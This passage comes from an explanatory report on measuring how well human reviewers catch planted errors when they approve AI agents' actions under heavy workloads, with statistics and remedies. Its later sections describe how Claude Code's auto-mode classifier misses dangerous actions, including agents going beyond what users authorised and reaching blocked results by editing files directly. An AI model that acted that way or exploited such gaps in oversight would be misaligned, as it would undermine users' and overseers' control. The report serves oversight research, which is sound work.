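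The team also needs 80 different errors, divided into four sets of 20 with similar difficulty. Each set appears at every level, but with different reviewers, and nobody sees the same error twice. Small differences in difficulty can badly distort the results. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that had no effect, then a test with three more easy items, out of 24, than the test before the course. More than half the time, scores improved by a statistically significant amount.

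### Who takes part and what they know

Everyone who does the job should take part if they agree to, including new staff and night-shift workers. A trial of volunteers alone could overstate the catch rate if careful people are more willing to be tested. Age may also matter. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, report that older people's searches suffer less when targets are rare. Results from students may therefore overstate how much an older workforce's catch rate would fall when errors are rare.

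A few people with no experience of the job should also take the quiet test. Robson and colleagues describe a commercial fingerprint test on which professionals did extremely well, but it turned out that people with no training could also get many of the answers right. If newcomers catch nearly all of the planted errors, the errors are too easy to be a good measure of the reviewers' skill.

Reviewers should know that the trial exists but not when they are in it. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may inflate accuracy, partly because forensic analysts behave differently when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 American study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on hidden samples than on announced ones, according to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*.

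Hundl and colleagues describe how a laboratory in Houston hides test cases in its ordinary work. Staff know about the programme but not which cases are tests. A separate quality division prepares the cases and submits the requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them as tests.

Consent could work similarly for the review team. Reviewers agree in advance that some of their shifts in the next six months will contain recorded items and planted errors. They can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason. Afterwards, the testers explain what happened and show each person their own results. Reviewers can still tell that they are taking a test at the quiet level.

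Managers should receive only group results, and nobody should use a person's score in decisions about pay, promotion or discipline. A reviewer who fears punishment for misses can avoid misses by objecting to everything. The scores are also too imprecise for judging individuals. Someone who catches 10 of 20 errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Rewards can also distort the trial. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward weakens the effect of rarity, so a bonus for each error caught would make reviewers look better than they are at work. They should have their normal pay and quotas. The Houston laboratory gives a Starbucks gift card to analysts who correctly identify a test case and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helps the laboratory disguise its test cases better, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of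 the programme. In a trial meant to measure ordinary attention, it would be better to ask reviewers at the end which items they had suspected.

Feedback during the trial should match the job too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, and this effect was larger in experiments that told them after every answer whether they were right. If reviewers seldom learn about their mistakes at work, giving them feedback during the trial could make them less willing to report rare errors than they are on the job.

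### Pass marks and stopping rules

The team should write down its pass marks, exclusions and method of analysis before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose the ones that make the results look best. It should base the pass marks on the catch rate that the safety argument needs, not on the rate reviewers seem likely to achieve. The lower end of the confidence interval should meet the pass mark, because a small trial can produce a high catch rate by luck.

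At each loaded level, the invented team might require the lower end of the range for the catch rate to be at least 60% and the false-alarm rate to be no more than 3%. The false-alarm limit matters because people with little skill can also have a high catch rate. In an experiment by Robson and colleagues, fingerprint experts recognised 77% of matching pairs and untrained people recognised 70%. But the untrained people also declared a match for 52% of the pairs from different fingers, compared with 12% for the experts.

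Reviewers' confidence should not count towards a pass, because it was a poor guide to missed defects in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Some participants misread evidence they had produced themselves.

The team should stop the trial at once if a planted action has a real effect, if the live queue lacks adequate cover, or if the workload is harming a reviewer. It may also stop when a pass is no longer possible, for example after the third miss in a test that allows two.

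The trial must not stop early because the results look good. Suppose a test requires 29 catches in a row, and the team keeps going until it gets them. Reviewers who truly catch only 90% of errors would have about a 79% chance of such a run somewhere in 300 errors. The team therefore has to fix the number of planted errors beforehand and include every one in the results.

### How many errors a pass requires

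If reviewers' true catch rate is R and each result is independent of the others, the chance that they catch all of n errors is Rⁿ. At a catch rate of 90%, this chance is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. So if reviewers catch 29 out of 29, the tester can say with 95% confidence that their true rate is above 90%. In general, the number required when nobody misses anything is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)

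If the test allows misses, the tester has to add up the chances of every result at least as good as the one allowed. With x misses allowed, n must be large enough that:

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) × (1 − R)ⁱ × Rⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n errors reviewers miss. For a 90% target and at most one miss, 46 errors are enough, because 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ is 0.048. The table gives the number of planted errors needed for 95% confidence.

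| Catch rate to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Engineers use the same numbers for machines. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, derives the method and gives 29 and 46 as examples. These are the numbers for 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but the guide's summary swaps the two percentages. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence would take 45 trials without a failure. In nuclear safety, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) discuss the common practice of running a computer simulation 59 times and taking the most extreme result as a limit that should cover 95% of cases. Using the second most extreme result instead takes 93 runs, and using the third takes 124.

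The 3/n rule given earlier for a clean sample also works for a test with no misses, so catching 59 out of 59 planted errors puts the true miss rate below about 5%. The Houston laboratory judged all 901 of its completed test cases satisfactory, which by this rule would put its failure rate below about 0.33%. That assumes the cases were independent, as difficult as real ones and strictly marked. But a fingerprint case could count as satisfactory even if no prints appeared, as long as the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

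The smallest number in each row gives the shortest test, but good reviewers are also most likely to fail it. Reviewers who truly catch 98% of errors would catch all 29 planted errors only 56% of the time, but they would pass a test with 61 errors and two allowed misses about 88% of the time. A team that expects to be well above the target should choose the longer test.

If each reviewer checks 300 items a shift and 1% of them are planted errors, each reviewer sees three planted errors per shift. If reviewers miss none, it takes about 10 reviewer-shifts to show a catch rate above 90%, about 20 for 95%, and about 100 for 99%. If the team planted errors in only 0.05% of items, to keep the base rate almost unchanged, the 95% test would take nearly 400 reviewer-shifts.

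### How many errors it takes to detect a fall

Comparing two load levels requires more errors, because both catch rates are uncertain. For catch rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of errors needed at each level is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 90% to 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 97 planted errors per level. A slightly more exact version gives 100. Smaller falls take many more errors to detect, with nearly 700 per level needed for a fall from 90% to 85%. The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is rarely true when one reviewer contributes many of them.

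### Why errors seen by the same reviewer count for less

Suppose ten reviewers each see 30 planted errors. The team then has 300 results, but from only ten people. If one reviewer approves nearly everything, nearly all of that person's 30 results will be misses for the same reason, and replacing that person could change the overall catch rate considerably.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. It is 0 if all reviewers have the same catch rate and 1 if each catches either everything or nothing. With m errors per reviewer, the number of independent results that the trial is worth is:

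effective number = total errors ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a ρ of 0.1, the 300 results are worth 300 ÷ 3.9, or about 77.

Studies of people searching for rare targets suggest that ρ could well be this high. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. In their own study, 141 students each looked for 27 targets at a base rate of 10% and found 40% of them on average. Their published figures imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce about 9. This gives a ρ of roughly 0.16, which would make the 300 results worth only 53 independent ones.

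Trained reviewers may differ less from one another than the students did, but some of the reasons the students differed could easily apply to reviewers too. Students who spent longer on displays without a target tended to find more targets (correlation 0.79). Those with better working memory and sustained attention also did better, as did more introverted students.

More planted errors can't fully make up for having few reviewers. However many errors each person sees, the effective number of independent results never exceeds the number of reviewers divided by ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, ten reviewers would need to see about 130 errors between them to equal 59 independent results. Five reviewers could never reach 59, because their limit is 50.

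This limit applies to claims about reviewers in general, such as anyone the company might hire for the job. If the claim covers only the five people who took the test, and each handles the same share of the work as in the trial, differences between them don't add sampling error. As long as all five stay, the 59 results can then count as nearly 59 independent results.

Anthropic's experiment avoided the problem by showing each tester only one dangerous command, but few organisations have 1,053 reviewers.

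Testing the same reviewers at every level makes the fall in catch rate easier to measure, because differences in their general ability largely cancel out. Some variation remains because some people's catch rates fall further than others'. Students in Peltier and Becker's study found 18 percentage points fewer targets at the 10% base rate than at 50%. A rough calculation from the results suggests that the true fall varied between people with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

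If reviewers varied that much in their response to load, a trial with ten reviewers would need about 195 errors per level, not 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75%. With twenty reviewers, it would need about 130. The trial above therefore uses 200 per level, and a team that can choose should recruit more reviewers before adding more errors.

Results also cluster by error. The 800 results in this trial come from only 80 errors, and if one of those is unusually hard, most of the ten people who see it will miss it. Rotating the errors through the levels keeps the comparison between levels fair, but the overall catch rate still depends on how well the 80 errors represent real faults. Mixed-effects logistic regression, a standard statistical model, can account for both kinds of clustering.

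### From raw counts to results

Suppose the trial gave the results below. Before counting false alarms, experts check every objection to an item without a planted error and remove the objections that were right. Otherwise, catching a natural error would count as a false alarm, which could add nearly half a percentage point to a false-alarm rate of only one or two per cent.

| | Quiet | Typical | Busy | Peak |
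|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 184 of 200 | 156 of 200 | 148 of 200 | 76 of 200 |
| Catch rate | 92% | 78% | 74% | 38% |
| 95% interval | 83% to 96% | 67% to 86% | 63% to 83% | 27% to 50% |
| False alarms | 12 of 200 | 541 of 20,800 | 309 of 19,300 | 160 of 20,050 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.96 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.10 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.36 |

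The intervals come from the Wilson formula, using 69 as the sample size instead of 200. This is the effective sample size for 20 errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1. Ignoring the clustering by reviewer would have given an interval of 72% to 83% for the typical level, which is too narrow. The wider intervals still don't account for clustering by error.

The fall between two levels should be calculated from each reviewer's difference between those levels, not by comparing the two intervals. The next table shows how many errors out of 20 each reviewer caught.

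| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Typical | 19 | 17 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 12 | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| Fall | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The average fall is 2.8 errors out of 20, or 14 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the ten falls is 1.69. Dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.53. For ten people, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from 8 to 20 points. A quiet test would have overstated how well this team does on an ordinary day.

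Anyone who calculates d′ for individual reviewers needs a correction for perfect scores. A common one, which Robson and colleagues describe, adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors. Reviewer 1's 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

The next table lists what different changes between two levels usually mean.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | What changes | Likely meaning |
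|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | c rises, d′ stays about the same | Reviewers want more evidence before they object |
| Falls | Stays the same or rises | d′ falls | Reviewers are worse at telling bad items from good ones |
| Falls | Falls in the same proportion | d′ falls and c rises | Reviewers may be approving a share of items unread |
| Rises | Rises | c falls, d′ stays about the same | Reviewers have become more suspicious, perhaps because they suspect a test |
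| Rises | Stays the same or falls | d′ rises | Reviewers have had practice, or the errors at this level are easier |

The team's results between the quiet and typical levels fit the first row. The criterion rises by about 0.5, and the small drop in d′ could be due to chance. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern when targets became rare: a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity. Their estimate of the shift may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The experiments are also only a rough guide to a queue where 0.5% of items are bad, because few of them used base rates below 1%.

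The four-point fall in the catch rate between the typical and busy conditions could also be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the drop in false alarms from 541 to 309, so reviewers have probably become a little more reluctant to object.

At peak load, reviewers catch 38% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. If they had only become more reluctant to flag items, with d′ still at 2.79, that false-alarm rate would go with a catch rate of about 65%. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are both about half of what they were at the busy level, as would happen if reviewers approved half of the items without reading them.

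Reading every item too hastily could produce similar figures, so the team should check the decision times. If reviewers are skipping items, many approvals will come within a second or two, while other decisions will take about as long as on a busy day. If they are rushing everything, nearly all decisions will take less time.

By the pass marks set earlier, the team passes at the typical and busy levels, where the lower ends of the intervals are 67% and 63%, but fails at the peak level, where the lower end is 27%.

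It also helps to write down the expected pattern beforehand, particularly when there are rival theories. In their study of AI overseers, Chen and colleagues predicted that d′ would fall if accounts of careful checking made the overseers gullible, and that the criterion would shift towards rejection if the accounts made them suspicious. Researchers running a human trial could likewise state whether they expect a heavier load to affect reviewers' ability to detect errors or their willingness to object.

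### Common faults and how they show

- **The tester got the answer wrong.** A planted item can be faulty in a way nobody intended. The Houston quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. When several good reviewers give the same unexpected answer, the testers should check the item before they count a mistake.
- **Reviewers recognise planted items.** The signs are the ones described earlier, such as fast rejections without a named fault and better results on errors that colleagues have already seen. Houston's analysts noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer and a batch of test kits with consecutive case numbers. The team should report the results with and without the items that reviewers say they recognised.
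- **The errors are too easy or too hard.** Nearly everyone catches them all, or nearly everyone misses them, at every level. The trial then finds no effect of load, whether or not there is one.
- **One level has easier errors.** The catch rate depends more on which set of errors people saw than on the load. Comparing the four sets within each level will reveal this.
- **"Not sure" answers distort the score.** In a study that Robson and colleagues discuss, handwriting examiners were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided 23%. Novices were right 80% of the time, wrong 12% and undecided 8%. Either group can look better, depending on how the undecided answers count. If reviewers can pass an item to someone else at work, the trial should allow it, but should also record what they would have decided alone.
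- **The load never arrives.** Reviewers finish early, or their decision times at peak look the same as on a typical day. Someone may have quietly helped with the queue, or the recorded items may have been simpler than usual.
- **Unfinished items disappear from the results.** The number of planted errors with a decision is lower at peak than at the other levels. If unreviewed items go through automatically at work, each one should count as a miss. If they wait until the next day, the trial should let them wait too.

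## What to change when reviewers miss too much

When reviewers fail a loaded test, the team can use the pattern of catches and false alarms to help decide what to change. In the invented trial, reviewers were more reluctant to object on a typical day than in the quiet test, and on the peak day they seemed to approve about half the items without reading them. Encouraging people to object could help on the typical day but would do little for items that nobody reads. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from laboratory search tasks and cancer screening, although studies of coding agents have tested automated checks.

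### Making reviewers readier to object

In 2007 Wolfe and several colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers and mixing rare targets with common ones. According to Peltier and Becker, the only change that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a partial success with decoys. People found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

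In the burst experiment, people searched 1,000 X-ray pictures of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the pictures contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 pictures, half of them with targets, interrupted the search. People missed no more targets at the 2% base rate than at 50%. But they raised more false alarms and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had changed their criterion, not their ability. Later studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells found a gain in d′ as well. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts restore d′ only for images where rarity had lowered it.

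Bursts take a lot of time because their effect fades within a few dozen pictures, so they have to be repeated often. The invented team would have to add 600 items to its daily 1,500 to match the proportion used in 2007. Time per item on a typical day would fall from 54 seconds to about 39, which is less than the 43 seconds reviewers have on a busy day but more than the 26 they have on the peak day. Working faster might cancel the benefit of the bursts, so a retest should count them as part of the workload. It should also include kinds of error that the bursts left out, because practice on one target may not help with another, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found.

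Chen and Howe tested a way to make time for the extra items. In breast screening in Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe had one person instead of two search each picture, and used the time saved for "catch trials", extra pictures that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the share of pictures containing a target from 4% to 44%. The participants were young adults who knew why the extra pictures were there. They looked for a faint letter T in one experiment and a fuzzy disc resembling a tumour in the other.

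With catch trials, people looked longer before deciding that a picture was clear (22.8 seconds instead of 13.5 in the letter experiment). They tended to find more targets than the pairs, but also to raise more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence of a higher d′, and Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. With only seven pairs each, the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference. Chen and Howe also did not test single readers without catch trials, so the results don't show whether either method beats one ordinary reader.

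If only the criterion has moved, a team may have an easier option, which is to reduce the time each objection takes. The invented team's reviewers spend ten minutes on every objection. If they returned to the 6% false-alarm rate of the quiet test, they would raise about 90 false alarms a day and spend 900 minutes on them, half of the team's time. At two minutes per objection, those false alarms would take 180 minutes, well below the 450 minutes that all objections take now. The earlier mammography experiment supports this option indirectly, because a cap on recalls moved the criterion but left d′ almost unchanged. If discouraging objections can move the criterion, removing the discouragement should move it back.

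The team could also change the question reviewers answer. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* had people pick out the part of each display that looked most like a target, whether or not a target was there. They missed far fewer rare targets and needed no training. A reviewer could point to the riskiest part of each command before deciding. This is an extrapolation from simple displays, and the extra step would add work to every item.

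Misleading people about their results can raise detection too. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which researchers gave people false feedback on 20% of the trials where they had correctly found nothing, telling them they had missed a target. The participants caught more targets but raised more false alarms. Reviewers who discovered such a deception would have little reason to trust genuine feedback afterwards.

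When people do badly even in a quiet test, the team may need to train them, give them better information or choose different reviewers. Peltier and Becker propose selecting people by their test scores. Five measures, including visual working memory and performance at a 50% base rate, accounted for more than half of the variation in how well their students found rare targets. Higher scorers found more targets without raising more false alarms. But these were students doing one laboratory task, and radiologists' test scores were a poor guide to their ranking in practice. A company that selects reviewers this way should check that those it chooses do better in a loaded test.

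### When a second reader adds little

Having a second person review each item may not catch many more errors. In the 2007 experiments, pairs missed about as many targets as their better member did alone. A second reviewer helps only if they might catch errors that the first one misses.

Some misses happen by chance, and others happen because the target is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* explains that if misses happen by chance, the probability of missing a target twice is the square of the probability of missing it once. Someone who misses 40% of targets by chance would miss only 16% on both looks. If the same 40% are always too hard to see, a second look finds none of them.

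Researchers can tell these cases apart by showing people the same displays twice. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) found that most misses were random. *Errors in visual search* reports that almost all misses may be random when targets are clearly visible, but that people repeatedly miss more of the faint targets. In these experiments, the same person looked twice. Two reviewers may differ more than that because they know different things, or they may miss the same things because they share the same training and the same long queue.

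The table shows this for the invented team's three grades of error, assuming that two reviewers' misses are unrelated within each grade and that either reviewer can stop an item.

| What the reviewer must do to see the fault | Share of real errors | Caught by one reviewer | Caught by at least one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the command | 40% | 90% | 99% |
| Open a file that is one click away | 40% | 60% | 84% |
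| Run something or compare two sources | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| All errors | 100% | 64% | 80% |

With an overall miss rate of 36%, two reviewers would catch 87% of errors (1 − 0.36²) if their misses were independent. They actually catch fewer because the errors one reviewer misses are mostly hard ones, which the other is likely to miss too.

The table's figures also hold only if the second reading takes no time away from the first. If the same five people read everything twice, they have about 27 seconds per reading, close to the peak pace. In the trial, reviewers at peak load caught 38% of planted errors. Two of them together would catch about 62% if their misses were unrelated, compared with 78% for one reviewer at the typical pace. The team therefore has to add staff or reserve second readings for the riskiest items. A second reviewer is also likely to catch more of what the first missed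 by running the code than by rereading it.

To retest, the team should give each planted error to both reviewers separately and count how often both miss it. If that rate is much higher than the product of their individual miss rates, either the errors are hard for both reviewers or both are short of time.

### Sending people fewer items

On the invented team's peak day, four people have 26 seconds for each item but need four minutes, and encouragement won't give them more time. The team can hire more people, delay some of the work or use an automated check to select which items people see. Turan's capacity model, described earlier, also supports sending people only a selection of the items.

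Whether this helps depends on how many bad items the automated check passes on to people. At four minutes per item, the team can review 450 items on a typical day and 360 on the peak day, not counting the time that objections take. If reviewers catch 92% of the bad items they see, as in the quiet test, the check would have to pass on about 85% of all bad items to match the current 78% catch rate on a typical day, and about 41% to match the current 38% on the peak day. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because the quiet test overstated how well reviewers perform. A check that passes on a share between the two thresholds would lower the catch rate on a typical day but could raise it substantially on the peak day.

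Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, and all were ones its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow the company to analyse their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with user approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

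Auto mode was still optional and Anthropic did not assign users to the modes at random, so the people who chose it may have had safer projects or given clearer instructions. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24. If they flagged 1,000 sessions in total from auto mode but only 381 from manual mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the modes were equally safe.

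The grading is another weakness. If the model that graded the sessions tends to miss the same harms as the classifier, the count would leave out harms that auto mode let through. Anthropic does not say whether people checked the grades.

Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody reviewed. Nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode does not apply such broad rules, so part of its advantage could come from checking more commands rather than from judging them better than people do.

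*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for an earlier version of auto mode. The test used AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for deploying and running software that make the user's aim clear but leave unclear how far the agent may go. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

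| What the test covered | Share of dangerous actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went too far | 17% |
| AmPermBench, only the 160 actions that the classifier checked | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all 253 actions | 81.0% |

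Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between 17% and 81% to workload. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample includes only errors that people noticed. With so few cases, the Wilson interval around 17% runs from about 9% to 30%.

AmPermBench also concentrates on the classifier's known weakness, which is judging what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not clearly authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Of the actions the classifier checked in AmPermBench, it blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed. That gives a d′ of about zero, so it could not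 distinguish the two kinds of action on these tasks.

The rest of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, because users can review and reverse the edits later. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions in AmPermBench. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly. In the clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped.

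Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It now blocks outright any action that would send code or secrets outside the user's environment, checks whether a destination is public, and looks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But none of Anthropic's listed changes covers edits inside the project, and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) still described those edits as going ahead without the classifier. More people now depend on the classifier because auto mode has become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Running AmPermBench on the current version would show how much the changes help with ambiguous requests.

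AmPermBench does not show that people would do better on the same tasks. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but most of its testers did not check that carefully. A team choosing between people and a classifier should test both on the same planted errors, including ambiguous ones and harmful file edits.

Reviewers also need a new test once a filter is in place, because their queue will have fewer items, a larger share of bad outputs and more borderline cases. Claude Code, for instance, returns to manual approvals after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A person may then have to judge a difficult command after going hours without seeing one.

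If a filter limits what reviewers see, somebody must keep checking what it hides. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for submarine crews that would show fewer low-value security alerts when the crew is busy. It would keep every hidden item for later audit and regularly send people a sample of items it could have handled alone. The paper's central assumption, that readings such as depth and nearby traffic can predict when people will review badly, is still untested. But any team could adopt the audit and the sampling, and would need both to know how many bad items its filter misses.

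### Breaks, rotation and forced delays

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They base these recommendations on earlier research and did not test them on people overseeing AI agents.

Breaks have the best support, because a 30-minute rest fully restored detection in Mackworth's fast-moving clock task. But for the airport screeners described earlier, shorter sessions would have helped little at low or medium workloads. A team should therefore first check whether its reviewers' catch rate falls late in a session.

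Breaks also use up reviewing time. If each of the invented team's reviewers took two extra ten-minute breaks, time per item would drop from 54 to 50 seconds on a typical day and from 26 to 24 on the peak day. The retest should compare whole shifts with and without the breaks, because comparing only the minutes before and after a break would leave out the effect of the faster pace during the rest of the shift.

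Rotating reviewers could reduce habituation, and could help them keep their skills if they do the task themselves part of the time. A single session might not show either benefit, so the retest needs the repeated rounds over several months described earlier, with some reviewers rotating and others not.

Forced delays have mixed results. According to Chen and Howe, making people wait before they answer can prevent hasty mistakes in easy searches, but longer search times did not reduce misses in a difficult one. A three-second lock on the "approve" button would barely slow careful reviewers, who would still be reading, and it might stop some reflexive clicks. It won't help people who spend the three seconds thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attribute most misses of rare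 targets to wandering attention.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest using planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or retraining. A single miss is a poor trigger because a reviewer with a catch rate of 78% misses more than one planted error in five even when nothing has changed. Two misses in a row would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, but with three planted errors per shift, the warning might come too late to help with that day's fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

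### When reviewers rely on the machine's warnings

Software that highlights suspicious items can make reviewers less careful with everything else. Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection, which marks possible cancers on an image. People find more cancers when the marks are right, but when the software fails to mark a cancer, they are more likely to miss it than if they had worked without the software.

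Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether a written message beside the image would avoid this problem. Their 152 participants, none of them medical experts, each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a simulated cancer. The software flagged 20 of the cancers and wrongly flagged 90 healthy images. Some participants saw "Cancer Present" with flagged images and others saw "Cancer Likely". Unflagged images had no message for half of the groups and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" for the rest.

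People missed fewer cancers when the software's message was definite and appeared only as a warning, though they still relied too much on the software. Patterson and Kunar had expected an explicit all-clear to discourage people from searching thoroughly. The advantage of definite wording is more surprising, because in earlier research people relied less on software when told it was fallible.

This suggests that an automated check on an agent's commands should warn reviewers about suspicious ones without labelling the others safe. The definite wording is harder to recommend because "Cancer Present" was wrong on 90 of the 110 images where it appeared, and reviewers who saw such a warning every day might learn to ignore it. The experiment lasted only about half an hour, and different people saw each version.

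Reviewers can also decide before they see the software's assessment. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which people did best when they examined the mammogram before any marks appeared. In Swaroop and colleagues' medicine puzzles, participants under time pressure also followed less of the AI's poor advice if they had answered first. Deciding first takes extra time on each item, so a busy team might do it only for high-risk actions.

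The retest must include planted errors that the software fails to flag. If it flags every one of them, reviewers who simply follow it will get a perfect score.

### Symptoms, remedies and retests

The team should change one thing at a time where it can, and use new planted errors of the same difficulty for each retest. Otherwise, an improvement might come from practice, easier errors or another change made in the same month.

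| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Strength of evidence | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate and false-alarm rate both fall, d′ holds steady | Errors are rare, or objecting is costly | Make objecting quicker, or add bursts of known errors with feedback | Good for bursts in picture searches, indirect for quicker objections | Both rates at full load, with kinds of error that the bursts left out |
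| Two reviewers miss the same items | The faults are hard to see, or both people are rushed | Give the second reviewer other tools or more time | Moderate, from laboratory searches | How often both miss the same planted error |
| Catch rate collapses on busy days, with many instant approvals | Too many items | Use an automated check to send people fewer items, or add staff | Mixed: favourable company data without random assignment, poor results on ambiguous tasks | The filter's misses and the reviewers' catch rate on the new queue |
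| Catch rate falls late in a session | Fatigue or wandering attention | Breaks or shorter sessions | Good for fast monitoring, weak for self-paced review | The same errors early and late, over whole shifts |
| Reviewers often try to withdraw an approval | Hasty clicks | A short delay or an undo button | Mixed, from laboratory searches | Slips, corrections and time per item |
| Catch rate falls over months, but quiet-test scores hold | Habituation | Rotation and fewer routine prompts | Weak: Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation but do not test it | Repeated rounds, with newer reviewers for comparison |
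| Misses cluster on items that the software did not flag | Over-reliance on the software | Show warnings but no all-clears, or have reviewers answer first | Moderate, from non-experts in laboratories | Planted errors that the software misses |
| Catch rate is low even in a quiet test | Missing skill or information | Training, better access to the project, or different reviewers | Weak for selection, which rests on correlations among students | A quiet test, then a loaded one |

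## How much a human check should count in a safety argument

A company that relies on human review usually has to persuade others, such as customers or regulators, that its system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. "People review every action" is a weak claim because it stays true however many dangerous actions the reviewers approve. A loaded trial allows a stronger claim about the share of dangerous actions they stop. Most of the evidence here on how much such a claim should count comes from chemical plants and nuclear control rooms, where engineers have long had to quantify human reliability.

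Safety cases for AI have tended to assume that oversight works. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case did not adequately specify what human oversight consisted of in practice. It also found the comparison between AI systems and human employees weak, because AI systems act faster, are more likely to fail in the same way at once, and may produce more than people can realistically check.

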